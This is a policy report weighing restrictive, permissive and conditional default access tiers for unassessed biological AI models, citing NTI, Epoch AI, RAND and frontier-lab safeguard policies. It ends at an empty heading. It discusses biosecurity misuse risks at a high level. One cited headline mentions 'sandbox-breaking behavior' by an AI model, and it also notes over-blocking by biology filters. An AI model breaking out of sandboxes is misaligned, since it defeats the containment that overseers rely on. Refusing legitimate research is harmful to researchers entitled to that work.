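# Where to place biological AI models that nobody has assessed

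## What a starting tier is and where untested models stand today

Biological AI models are machine-learning models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological things. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a predictive model that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the three-dimensional shape it will fold into. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, is a generative model. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, and it can write new DNA sequences around a million letters long. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and that 16 of the resulting phages were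 viable in the laboratory.

Writers also use "biological design tool" and "biological AI tool", and they differ on what they include. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) counts components of automated laboratory workflows as well as models. In this report, "biological AI model" does not include general chatbots, however well they answer questions about biology, though some published counts do include them.

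Most of these models pose little danger. A few have what biosecurity specialists call misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning they could help someone cause biological harm. The same ability often has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, a model that estimates how readily a new virus spreads helps vaccine designers, but could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Because risk varies so much between models, several groups have proposed tiers, which are risk levels that determine who may use a model and in what form.

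A tiered scheme places models by assessing them, but very few biological AI models have been assessed. The scheme therefore needs a rule for where to put unassessed models in the meantime, and the tier it gives them is called the starting tier, or default tier. Proposals for this rule come in three kinds. Under a restrictive start, an unassessed model stays behind access controls until somebody shows it to be safe. Under a permissive start, the developer may release it freely until somebody shows it to be dangerous. Under a conditional start, whether the model is restricted depends on features that anyone can see without an assessment, such as its training data.

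### How one scheme ties access to risk

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a four-level scheme. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) starts from what a developer can hand over. The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. With the code and the training data, a competent user with enough computing power can build an equivalent model from scratch. The weights are the numerical parameters that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the code has the finished model and can run it, train it further on other data, remove any built-in safeguards and pass it on. Once a developer releases open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, nobody can recall the copies.

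The alternative is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let people query it through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests and shut off accounts. Managed access means giving a model only to users who pass checks, often through an API. Carter and Butchello set the checks according to the risk level and the form of access.

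| Risk level | Example model in the NTI scheme | Who may have the full model (code, data, weights) | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts from protein sequences and structures whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general foundation model trained on large and diverse protein or genome sequences, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
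| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus commonly used to carry gene therapies, so that existing immunity does not stop them; unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

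Moving from a download to an API lowers the requirement by one step at every level above the first. The checks differ considerably between steps. An "identifiable, legitimate user" needs little more than a working email address and an affiliation with an institution or relevant group. A user with a "reason" must also complete a video call or show government-issued ID, and give some evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. For a "specific project", the developer also checks grant papers or institutional oversight, and may call a colleague of the applicant. A proposal to "restrict" an unassessed model could therefore mean anything from requiring a registration form to reviewing project plans.

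Carter and Butchello would prefer to set a model's level through a full risk assessment, which draws on biosecurity experts and weighs the model's capabilities together with the likelihood that a malicious person could use them successfully. They acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise and money for this. For use "in the absence of a full risk assessment", they list misuse scenarios for eight types of tool and three factors that should raise a rating: new experimental training data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to generalise across many kinds of organism. The developer reads these, compares the model with the examples in the table and chooses a level.

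This is a shortcut to a rating, and it leaves two gaps. First, developers can reach different answers from the same guidance. Generalising widely counts as a reason for a higher level, yet the example at level 2 is a model that generalises "across many domains of life", apparently kept low by its lack of experimental validation. Second, the scheme assigns no level to a model whose developer never uses the guidance. One could infer a starting tier above level 1, because Carter and Butchello want full, open release only for level 1 tools, and an unrated model is not known to be at that level. One could equally infer that an unrated model probably belongs near the bottom, because they expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. They do not choose between these readings.

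### Where a model starts, who must prove, and how much

In a criminal trial, the accused starts out as not guilty, the prosecution has to produce the evidence, and the evidence has to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These three rules are easy to confuse, but any one can change while the other two stay the same. In a civil suit, the claimant also has to produce the evidence but can win by showing that the claim is more likely true than not.

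The same three settings apply to a biological AI model. The starting tier is the tier the model is in on the first day. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence to move it to another tier, which could be the developer, a regulator, or perhaps a funder. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be, and it could range from a signed statement by the developer to months of testing by outside experts.

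A model's starting tier doesn't determine who bears the burden of proof, although people tend to assume it does because restrictive starts usually put the burden on the developer and permissive starts usually put it on the authorities. A legislature could restrict every unassessed model but have the restriction lapse after ninety days unless an agency gives grounds for keeping it, which would put the burden on the agency. The starting tier also doesn't determine how much proof is required. If a legislature restricted every unassessed model but released each one as soon as its developer filed a two-page declaration, the restriction would hold back very little. Two people may agree that unassessed models should begin under access controls and still disagree about almost everything that matters to a working laboratory, because one would accept a checklist as proof of safety and the other would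 want experiments.

A rebuttable presumption is a legal term for a starting position that evidence can overturn. In this case, it is a classification that holds unless the developer or the regulator shows it to be wrong. All three starting rules are rebuttable presumptions in principle. Whether anyone can rebut them in practice depends on the burden of proof, the standard of proof, and whether there is someone able to carry out an assessment and someone else able to accept the result.

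### Defaults that nobody wrote down

A starting tier can be set by a rule, or it can be the default treatment a model gets when no rule applies. Most biological AI models now get the default. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 American and 4 British laws, policies and guidance documents that might bear on AI models for protein design. It found no enforceable requirement that applies when such a model produces a design. The closest American instruments, which cover screening of synthetic DNA orders and oversight of dangerous pathogen research, apply only later, when somebody orders the DNA or starts a covered experiment. A 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to assess biological risks from AI, but the president revoked it in January 2025. The paper came out of a weekend hackathon in April 2026, covers one category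 of model in two countries, and had no independent legal check, so it is weak evidence about the law in general. Some laws elsewhere cover AI models above a certain size, but most biological AI models are far too small to qualify.

Where no rule applies, developers decide how to release their models, and outside pressures affect that decision. Universities build the great majority of publicly documented biological models, and university groups need to publish. Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make data and tools openly available. One group at an American national laboratory kept an epidemic model closed on its government sponsor's instructions and found very few journals that would accept papers about it. Companies have reasons to restrict access, often commercial ones. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold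 3 through a hosted service and gives the weights to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale, which makes protein models, offers its large ESM3 model through an API and releases a smaller version openly for academic research.

Biological AI models tend to be released openly, though often only in part. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. About 58% come with open code for running them, 46% with their training data and 23% with open weights. Only 3.8% are available solely through an API. The low share with open weights is less reassuring than it seems, because code and data together are often enough to rebuild a model, and many of these models are small. The smallest training runs for which Epoch AI has estimates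 take roughly a day on one graphics processor.

A law that placed untested models in a permissive tier by default would therefore change little about who can download which models. But it would establish who can move a model to another tier and on what evidence, and developers would know in advance that this may happen. Without a rule, a model that turns out to be dangerous has no tier to move to, and nobody is responsible for moving it.

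### How many models nobody has assessed

Epoch AI's database gives the most recent measure. Only 2.5% of the 1,196 models, or about 30, have a documented risk assessment from before release, which Epoch AI defines as a formal process such as threat modelling or consultation with biosecurity experts. Frontier language models, the large general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, make up 60% of those 30. The other dozen or so, including Evo 2, amount to roughly one in a hundred models in the rest of the field.

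The true number is probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the details from published papers, and people checked every field for only 72 of the entries. A group that consulted a biosecurity expert but did not mention it in the paper would count as having done nothing, and models that drug companies keep in-house do not appear. But even if the database missed four assessments for every one it recorded, about 95% of the biological models would remain unassessed.

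The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) gives nearly the same share for an earlier Epoch AI dataset of just over 360 models, and the two may well be the same survey. Safeguards in that dataset include filtering dangerous sequences out of the training data, refusing certain requests and controlling access. These figures don't show how many models have been assessed, because a developer can add safeguards without assessing a model, or assess it and conclude that it needs none. In the newer database, 3.2% of models have safeguards, or 1.4% excluding frontier language models. The number of models on record more than tripled between the two datasets, but the share with safeguards stayed about the same.

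The broadest attempt to rate biological tools from the outside is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Toby Webster and colleagues published in September 2025 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND Europe staff member, describes the method. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. It collected 890 candidates from the scientific literature, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107, and neither source explains the difference. The team shortlisted 367 tools that might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, then chose 57 of them, aiming for a range of tasks,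 technical designs and misuse-relevant capabilities within each category.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the two scores into a composite. It rated 13 tools Red, which signals high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for a closer look case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

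That last figure is weaker evidence than readers often assume that the most dangerous tools are the easiest to get. Availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with the same abilities. Chan and colleagues report a finding from the index that avoids this problem. Across the 57 tools, misuse-relevant capability and accessibility were not correlated, so developers of the more worrying tools did not restrict access more than other developers did. This is to be expected when no rule applies and few developers have checked what their models can do.

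A Red rating also does not show that a tool is dangerous. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools through evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from a system. The index is a screening exercise, and testing may show that some of its 13 Red tools deserve a lower rating. The index also does not name the 57 tools, which Manlangit and colleagues interpret as a precaution against pointing malicious users to them. As a result, a university group cannot look up whether its own model, or the one it built on, has a rating.

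About 1,070 tools in the pool received no rating because the team was looking for frontier tools and set the others aside. This makes it hard to use the 13 in 57 as an estimate of how many unassessed models are dangerous. RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. It plans to search the web automatically for new tools, partly automate the first screening that decides which ones experts examine, publish summaries, give trusted governments more detailed results, and offer developers a calculator for rating their own models. RAND describes the project as still under development and has rated no tools beyond the original 57.

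Chan and colleagues report that almost as many tools in the index appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's newer database are existing models that a developer trained further on a specialised dataset. Assessing the original model does not establish what an adapted version can do, so each completed rating may be followed by several new models that need their own.

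### One unassessed model under each rule

Suppose a five-person university group trains a genome model on a large public collection of DNA sequences from bacteria, plants, animals and some viruses. They have tested it only on standard prediction tasks and have done no laboratory work. Nobody has assessed whether it can do anything harmful. It looks most like the level 2 example in the NTI scheme, but that is a guess from its outward description. The group has a paper ready and wants to put the model online tomorrow.

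Today, a model's developers would upload its code and weights to a public hosting site, the journal would approve, and nothing further would happen.

A permissive starting tier gives the same result on the first day. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the model, and some people will adapt it. For its tier to change, someone outside the group has to choose to test the model or a close relative of it, then persuade the scheme's administrator that the model has a serious misuse-relevant capability. The hosting site would then take the model down, and the group would have to check users before sharing it or any later version. People who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies.

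Now suppose the rule is restrictive and starts unassessed models at level 3. At first, only the group's members can use their model. Researchers elsewhere can request the weights, but each must show who they are and why they need the model. If the group sets up an API, users need only an institutional affiliation, but somebody has to pay for the servers and keep the checks going after the doctoral student who built the system has left. Carter and Butchello expect even the simpler checks at level 2 to be hard to sustain for institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. For the model to become freely available, the group must show that its misuse-relevant capabilities are very low. There is no established method for evaluating such models, so it is not obvious what the group should submit or who would judge it. If nobody can answer that, the model remains restricted for good, whether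 or not it is dangerous. If the rule placed unassessed models at level 2 instead, outsiders could register with an institutional email address and get the weights the same day, and anyone could use an API.

Under a conditional start, a model's tier depends on something the group has to look up. Suppose the rule restricts models whose training data include viruses that infect people. The group checks the list of sequences it downloaded, which might take an afternoon. If it finds no such viruses, the model starts open and the rest follows as under the permissive rule. If it finds some, the model starts restricted. The group can then get it moved by showing through paperwork that the list was wrong and the sequences come from something harmless, or by having the model assessed, which is as difficult as under the restrictive rule. The group could also drop the sequences, retrain the model and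 release it openly. Under a restrictive start, dropping the sequences would help the group only after an assessment, and under a permissive start it would not help at all.

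## The case for restricting a model until it is shown safe

Restricting a model until it is shown safe places a heavy burden on the five-person genome group, whose model is probably harmless. Defenders of the rule accept this because nobody yet knows which models are harmless, and they think it is safer to find out before release than after. Their argument has four premises: the worst outcome is a catastrophe, a developer can lift a restriction but can't take back open weights, experts have predicted AI capabilities poorly, and the developer knows the model better than anyone else does.

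### The worst case

Jonas Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, gave an early statement of the first premise in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He distinguished chatbots, which put existing knowledge within reach of more people, from biological design tools, which could raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the most damage that even a highly skilled group could do. Design tools might do this by helping someone create pathogens substantially worse than any in nature. He called a deliberate attack of this kind a low-probability scenario, since very few people want to kill indiscriminately. The premise still holds if the harm is large enough that a small probability matters.

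The most awkward objection comes from Sandbrink's own paper. Misusing a design tool would take skill, money and repeated rounds of laboratory work. People who have all of these probably already have legitimate access to the tools or know how to get round the controls, and Sandbrink concedes that access controls would do little to stop them. An identity check would mostly keep out people who could not have used the model anyway.

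There are two replies. The first is that Sandbrink expected language models to make design tools usable by people with less training, and the checks would then begin to exclude people who pose a risk. Researchers now test for this, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark that measures how well language models operate protein design tools. The second is that skilled people do not always avoid the monitored route. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is the company's own account, and it does not establish that the scientists wanted a weapon or could have made one. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and stop it because the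 model ran on its servers. The developer of an open model would not have seen what they did with a downloaded copy.

### Mistakes that a developer can take back

A developer that restricts a harmless model by mistake can release it later, but nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once they are released. Waiting therefore keeps both choices open, and how valuable that is depends on how likely and how serious each mistake would be. Sandbrink applies the same reasoning to the whole field. He argues that governing general-purpose design tools may become much harder if open release becomes the norm, whereas governments can add controls to a hosted interface if the danger grows.

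Critics answer that restrictions are harder to reverse than this suggests. Lifting a restriction after a year does not undo the delay to a group's research, and someone must be responsible for lifting it. Withholding the weights also achieves little if the code and training data are public.

A defender can deal with the last point by restricting code and data as well, as Carter and Butchello do at their higher levels. Some evidence on the others comes from Anthropic, which uses automated filters to stop its models from answering certain biology requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, after too many false alarms, the company cut blocked biology requests on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Three months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests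 than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

Companies loosen restrictions, at least when paying customers complain and the company can count the requests it wrongly blocked. A university group that turns away a researcher in another country may never learn that this was a mistake, and has no commercial reason to check. A rule restricting academic models would probably need an expiry date or a scheduled review if it is to loosen over time too.

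### Bad forecasts and well-informed developers

Specialists have repeatedly failed to foresee what biological and AI tools would do. Sandbrink writes that when scientists first explored the gene-editing method CRISPR, no one predicted that it would lead to gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. He also wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether large models trained only on biological sequences would lead to significant advances in design. Within three years, researchers had used the Evo models to write the working phage genomes that Chan and colleagues describe. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked participants when an AI model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most said after 2030. Tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, suggested that an OpenAI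 model had done so by April 2025.

These errors were all underestimates, but forecasters can also overestimate. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with access to language models from mid-2025. It found no statistically significant overall benefit from the AI. Many participants in both groups failed to finish, which made a real effect harder to detect, and the AI seemed to help with some individual steps. More than a year after the models' release, this result leaves open whether they were dangerous.

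That uncertainty is a more serious problem for the restrictive rule than an occasional overestimate. If nobody can reliably judge what a model can do, nobody can show that it is safe, so the uncertainty that justifies restricting the model would also keep it restricted indefinitely.

A developer that cannot say what its model can do in absolute terms may still be able to show that it can do no more than another model that experts have already assessed. Anthropic (2026) made this argument in October about Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model. The company ran only automated tests for biological risk, without human experts or participants. It concluded that Haiku fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons because Haiku was well below stronger models that it had already judged to fall short. A university group could make the same argument if someone had assessed a stronger model of the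 same type, but nobody has done this for most kinds of biological model.

The remaining premise is that the developer knows the model best. The genome group knows which sequences it used, which tests it ran and which results it left out of the paper. For the same reason, courts sometimes put the burden of proof on the party that alone holds the facts. But a machine-learning group may not know how someone could misuse its model, since it may include nobody who has worked with a pathogen. It also wants to publish, which could bias its judgment. A sensible rule would require the group to supply its records for someone else to judge.

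This premise supports less than its defenders usually claim. It is a reason to place the burden of proof on the developer, but a legislature could also do that under a permissive start, for instance by allowing immediate release and requiring documentation on the model within six months. Defenders of a restrictive start would answer that by then the developer has its paper, the weights are public, and the developer has little reason left to do the work.

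### The precautionary principle and its critics

This reasoning is a form of the precautionary principle, which environmental law has used since the 1970s and which has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to biological models, this means that "nobody has proved genome models dangerous" is not a sufficient reason to do nothing. It does not settle where an unassessed model should start, because a government could satisfy it by starting models with few restrictions and running a well-funded testing programme.

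The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners wrote in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For an unassessed model, that would mean restricting it at first and requiring the developer to show that it is safe.

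Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the weak version of the precautionary principle is unobjectionable but that the strong version is useless as a guide because it forbids every option, including restriction, which has its own risks. Long trials for new medicines protect patients from bad drugs but delay good ones. Access controls on protein models could likewise delay a vaccine, and some people would die as a result. A regulator who must prevent every possible harm can therefore neither release the model nor restrict it. Sunstein thinks the strong version seems useful only because people notice some dangers more readily than others. People can easily picture an engineered pandemic, for example, but seldom think of patients harmed by a delayed drug.

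Philosophers have answered by limiting the precautionary principle. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), divides any version of it into three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution should follow. He requires the precaution to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A consistent precaution does not itself create a harm that the same version of the principle would require us to prevent. An efficient one is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. Sunstein's paradox arises when the evidence requirement is so low that any imaginable harm counts. Requiring a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe instead rules out some options and leaves others.

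Whether restricting every unassessed biological model passes the consistency test depends on how strict the restriction is. A regulator could allow access only for specific projects, after checking grant papers and calling a colleague, as at the top level of the NTI scheme. This rule could well fail the test, because natural epidemics also kill millions, and shutting most vaccine researchers out of their tools could plausibly lead to a great many deaths. A rule that only asks users to register with an institutional email address passes, because it is hard to see how it could lead to a catastrophe, but it would not stop a malicious person who has such an address.

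The case for restricting every model is hard to make because checks light enough to impose on all of them offer little protection, while effective checks are hard to justify for a model that predicts whether two proteins will bind.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) reaches a similar conclusion. Gardiner, also a philosopher, would let people choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, some of the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes, and they care little about the gains they give up by playing safe. Biological models arguably meet the first two conditions. They meet the third only if the restriction barely hinders researchers, since almost everybody cares about new medicines. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower principle for catastrophic risks, on condition that regulators also count the dangers of the precaution.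 So his objection applies more to an automatic rule than to restricting models that have a plausible route to mass harm.

### Companies that could not rule it out

The nearest working example of restricting a model until it is shown safe comes from the companies that make large chatbots. From October 2024, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy required the company to show, with evidence, that a new model was sufficiently far below certain danger thresholds. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that stricter safeguards applied both to models that had reached a threshold and to models it had not yet determined were far enough below one.

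Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed this test, and Anthropic released it with ordinary protections. Claude Opus 4 did not pass in May 2025, because it scored clearly higher on tests related to weapons and some outside testers said it behaved differently from anything they had examined. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model needed stronger safeguards, but "could not rule out the need" for them. Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers for a narrow range of content related to biological weapons, monitoring to catch attempts to get past the filters, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some filters. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing put the model below the threshold.

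OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the model without these safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI used almost identical wording for GPT-5, and Marshall and colleagues report that it kept the "High" classification for GPT-5.5 in 2026. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its own critical threshold but still applied precautionary measures.

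Anthropic no longer says that it cannot rule the danger out. In October 2026 it said that it treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even the small Haiku 5.5 as meeting the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds, which covers significant help with known weapons, but not the higher one, which covers novel weapons. Newer models are more capable, so this may be correct. But Anthropic (2026) had admitted in February that biology sits in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive. A company in that position may keep treating each new model as dangerous without finding out whether the first one was.

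The restrictions have also grown beyond a narrow filter. As of November 2026, Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply for the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme for the life sciences. This is managed access in Carter and Butchello's sense, at a company with the staff to run it.

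### Why universities are a different case

NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommends the approach to developers "across industry and academia". Industry can follow that advice far more easily than academia. Anthropic and OpenAI already ran their models on their own servers, had user accounts, and employed people to watch for abuse. To treat a model as dangerous, they added filters to a service the public could keep using, and Anthropic says the cost to the company was reasonable. A university group that normally uploads its weights would have to withhold them, then build and staff a service it never planned to have.

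Chatbot companies can also be selective about what they restrict. Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, argue that the great majority of biology should stay open to everyone. Their benchmark sorts 542 questions into 249 that a chatbot should refuse for general users because they relate to catastrophic harm, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that it should always answer. A company can sort questions this way because they all pass through its servers. Nobody can do this for a genome model that users download, so the developer must make one decision for the whole model.

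The two cases also begin from different evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models extensively and remained in doubt, whereas almost all biological models are untested. Ignorance about a model nobody has examined is a weaker reason for alarm than doubt that remains after a serious attempt to resolve it. Anthropic also does not extend its demands to every developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a frontier developer whose model reaches the lower biological threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide such arguments and avoid burdening smaller ones unnecessarily.

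### Who would apply the rule to biological models

No published proposal appears to restrict every unassessed biological model. The closest is Sandbrink's tentative suggestion that developers of general-purpose design tools consider moving from open access to structured access, his term for use through a hosted interface. Developers could later limit sensitive capabilities to users who prove their identity. Structured access could be compulsory for a smaller group of tools, such as those that could help someone evade the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Tests before release could help identify these tools.

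Sandbrink's proposal would cover the university group's genome model because it is general-purpose, whether or not anyone had assessed it. It would not cover many of the small specialised tools that make up much of the field, although he notes that some of these could also be misused. He valued open publication of biological software, and in 2023 he described the risks from design tools as mostly still to come. He also recognised that many developers could not afford to keep an interface running, and suggested that a publicly maintained platform check users for them.

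The NTI scheme can be read in two ways. It comes close to restricting a model until it is shown safe only on the reading that keeps unrated models out of the lowest risk level.

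## The case for leaving a model open until it is shown dangerous

Most developers of biological models already release them without asking anyone, and many think this is right. The fullest defence of their position is Rivera's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit that links university and company researchers. Sebastian Rivera, a postdoctoral researcher there, concluded that managed access would probably hinder legitimate science more than it would improve security. He writes in the first person and may not speak for every EBRC member. He does not discuss starting tiers by name, but he argues that nobody has shown access controls to be proportionate to the danger from current models, which implies that an unassessed model should stay open.

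### How many models could do serious harm

The permissive rule makes most sense if dangerous models are rare. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post from around 2024 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Halstead says that most biological AI models present limited risks. The ways researchers use AI support his view. CAS, which indexes the scientific literature, analysed 11,259 documents on AI and genomes from 1989 to 2026 and found that most concerned prediction and clinical genetics. It would be hard to do much harm with a model that spots disease-causing mutations in a patient's genome.

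A rule that leaves models open by default still has to identify the few exceptions, and a model that looks harmless by itself may supply one step in a more dangerous process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that several of the more than 50 experts at a June 2025 roundtable in Washington said worrying capabilities often come from multiple tools working together. A defender of open release can reply that this is a poor reason to restrict every tool, since almost any model could contribute to some dangerous combination, and that it would be better to restrict only the few that nobody can easily replace.

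### What biological models can now design

In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, gave the claim of low risk its strongest official support in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The committee asked what AI adds to three tasks of increasing difficulty. It found that existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, though the harm would probably be local. They might predict some features that make an existing pathogen more virulent, but only within narrow limits. No existing tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do it.

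The main obstacle was a lack of data. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 proteins whose shapes scientists had measured over decades. To learn what makes a virus dangerous, a model would need genomes paired with measurements of how each virus behaves, and few such pairs exist. Researchers had deposited more than 15 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus in a shared database, but had tested only a small fraction for traits such as escaping antibodies. Designers of the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies have much better data than most, and the National Academies committee noted that even they needed repeated rounds of laboratory testing.

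Six months later, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute released the phage genomes written with the Evo models. King, Driscoll and colleagues describe the work in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, which *Science* published in August 2026. The team started from ΦX174, a phage with only about 5,400 letters of DNA, and trained the models further on thousands of its relatives. They built 285 of the designs, and 16 worked. Some of the new phages reproduced faster than ΦX174. One used a distant relative's protein that human engineers had failed to make work, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*.

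The committee's finding is now partly out of date, because an AI model has written complete genomes for new viruses. This is still a long way from designing a new human pathogen. The phages are more than 90% similar to natural ones, they infect only *E. coli*, and the researchers gave the models a natural virus to copy. In *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, an essay for a group that campaigns against risky research, the virologist Wain-Hobson points out that the team had 14,266 genomes from one group of phages to train on. He argues that there would be very little data for more ambitious requests.

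Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, is less confident that missing data will limit models. She told Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, that nobody knows whether a model would need data on a particular virus to recreate it, or whether a general collection of viral genomes would be enough. How quickly early signs of the ability would lead to reliable design is also unknown. If general collections are enough, the scarcity of specialised data offers much less protection than the committee hoped.

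In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in October 2026, a bioengineering researcher writes that AI tools now outperform experts at some design tasks and help moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. The researcher adds that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and that anyone using them still needs suppliers and a laboratory. The researcher rates AI's ability to help modify viruses higher than the committee does, and its ability to help create wholly new ones about the same. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center likewise see AI-assisted pathogen design as a long-term danger, and AI's help to inexperienced people as a more immediate one.

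Rivera anticipated some of this in his white paper, which appeared in the same month as the first version of the phage study. He limits his case to current models and expects tools that merit stronger controls in the near to medium term. He wants the Department of Energy's national laboratories to prepare computing facilities where academics could offer such tools under tiered access. A government that accepted his argument would therefore have to keep checking whether the claim of low capability still held, and the evidence arrives slowly. One participant at the June 2025 roundtable observed that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested AI models from 2022.

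### From a design to something physical

Many protein designers argue that a design on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. At a workshop in January 2025, several made this argument and added that finding a design that works takes extensive laboratory testing. The workshop followed up on ten voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI. A group led by members of RosettaCommons, a network of laboratories that develops protein-modelling software, and the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington published them in March 2024, and 186 people had signed by April 2025. The signatories promise, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

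The phage study supports their second point, since 269 of the 285 designs failed even though scientists have studied ΦX174 for decades. But Rivera does not think this settles the matter, because better models will produce more reliable designs and their users will need to test fewer of them. The researcher in War on the Rocks reports that a larger share of designs already work for proteins meant to bind to a target.

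Early evidence also supports Sandbrink's expectation that language models would make design tools easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents built on language models could carry out the first steps of using biological tools. They recommended further tests of whether agents can complete a design.

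The need to physically build a design is a bigger obstacle for novices than for the skilled groups whose potential for harm worried Sandbrink. Halstead notes that thousands of people can already build viruses from scratch without AI. A defender of open release can argue from this that the danger exists anyway and that models add little to it. But these people can already do the laboratory work, so a more dangerous design could be exactly what they lack. The defender's best reply is that even skilled people have to buy materials, and suppliers can check their orders.

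### Screening DNA orders

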